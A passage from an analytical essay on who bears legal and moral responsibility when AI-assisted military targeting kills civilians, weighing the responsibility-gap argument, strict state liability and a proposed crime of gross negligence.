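These conditions are easier to apply to a helicopter hatch than to a neural network. A government can specify an error rate, but it can hardly approve how millions of internal values combine to recognise a lorry. A supplier that discovers its model fails in snow and tells nobody should also lose this defence. But the kind of protection the court granted in *Koohi* does not depend on precise specifications, so the company might still win. Courts can also dismiss a case because it would require them to judge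 military decisions, or because the evidence is secret. The families would need the target file, the model version and the test results, and the Pentagon could try to withhold all three.

The customer is therefore best placed to hold a supplier to account. A military can write a maximum error rate into the contract, require the supplier to report every fault it finds, and refuse to pay for a system that fails. Palantir says it is not responsible for the data underlying Maven, which may be correct under its contract. If so, the Pentagon has to assign that responsibility to someone else or negotiate a different contract.

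### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have argued that there may be nobody to blame for what some machines do. Andreas Matthias set out the general argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for what a machine does if they know how it works and can control it. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict. If they could not have predicted or prevented what it did, it is unfair to blame them, and we cannot blame the machine either.

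In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applies a similar argument to weapons. He considers who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime: the programmers, the commander or the machine. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and they did not choose the target. The commander ordered the mission, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, the order did not determine what it attacked. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

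The 1,000 strikes show a weakness in this argument. The commander can predict how many strikes will be wrong, even if not which ones. That is enough to hold him responsible for accepting the risk, just as an airline that skips engine inspections is responsible for a crash even if it could not have known which aircraft would fail. Sparrow partly anticipates this objection, accepting that a commander who knows a weapon may hit the wrong targets takes on responsibility by using it. He argues that holding the commander responsible becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. But current systems have measurable error rates and limits set by humans, so Sparrow's argument applies better to hypothetical machines than to Lavender or Maven.

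Others reply that the responsible people are easy enough to find by looking at decisions made before the attack. Bo points out that planners choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that such platforms can flag old data and prompt further checks. If a system at Minab used outdated data, Bo argues, the failure to configure it properly was itself a breach of the duty to take precautions. Völkerrechtsblog warns against describing the strike only as "human error", because software may have shaped what the last person saw. This does not excuse the people involved, but it means investigators should also question those who chose, tested and configured the software.

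*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* argues that problems in assigning responsibility for autonomous weapons come not from AI but from existing weaknesses in the law of armed conflict, especially its unclear treatment of mistakes. The 1999 embassy strike in Belgrade supports this, because a wrong target file led to it and no AI was involved.

These replies show that somebody is nearly always responsible for a decision that led to the strike, but not that this person is guilty of a crime. Responsibility in a targeting process is often divided among many people, each of whom made a small mistake or relied on a colleague to catch one. If none of them was reckless, 120 children can die without anyone having committed a war crime. AI can make this worse by adding more people to the process and giving each of them another reason to assume that a person or a machine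 has already checked.

If everyone did all the feasible checks and the tests were sound, but one target in 1,000 was still wrong, it would be unjust to punish anybody for that strike. The absence of a culprit in such a case is not a defect in the law, though the victim's family still needs compensation.

### Strict liability and a crime of negligence

In *War Torts* (2016), the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed holding states strictly liable for such harm. A state whose autonomous weapon caused a serious violation would owe compensation even if nobody had been at fault. The 1972 Space Liability Convention is a precedent, making a launching state absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million.

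Strict liability would fit the 1,000 strikes well, because the state would pay for all 100 errors and nobody would have to prove what the commander knew. It could also encourage better checking if the payments were large enough. Suppose each wrong strike costs the state $1 million, and extra checks costing $20 million would reduce the errors from 100 to 30. The checks would save $70 million in payments. But after Kunduz, the United States paid families $6,000 for each person killed. At $6,000 per wrong strike, all 100 errors would cost the state $600,000, so it would have no financial reason to spend $20 million on checks.

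A rich state might still choose to pay compensation rather than take more care. States also control much of the evidence, and they cannot be made to pay for strikes that nobody knows about. If the rule covered only strikes involving AI, families would also have to prove that software had contributed. After nine months, the public still cannot tell what part Maven played at Minab. A better rule would require the state to compensate for every strike on a wrong target, whatever tools its staff used. States would have to agree to this, and they have shown little interest in doing so.

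A crime of negligence would make individuals criminally liable. States could add one because the opening words of Article 30 allow other provisions to set a different mental element. Some national law already goes further: Germany's Code of Crimes against International Law punishes commanders who negligently fail to supervise their subordinates, although a subordinate must still have committed an international crime. A new offence could drop that condition and apply to anyone who causes an attack on civilians through gross negligence.

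The main advantage is that officers could no longer plead ignorance. An officer who never measured the error rate would be as open to prosecution as one who measured it and carried on. The main objection is that a court would judge, with time and hindsight, decisions that soldiers made under fire. Soldiers who fear prosecution may hesitate when they need to defend themselves or others. Prosecutors may also charge the person who signed the approval, who often has the least time and the least control over the system.

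Limiting the offence to decisions that people had time to make would answer much of this objection. It could cover those who approve a system for use, set its cut-off, maintain the target database or order strikes on fixed sites, but not troops in contact with the enemy. The law would have to define gross negligence specifically, for example as using a system without any estimate of its error rate or ignoring repeated warnings that its data were out of date. Prosecutors would still need the records, and in most countries they would have to request them from the armed forces that carried out the strike.
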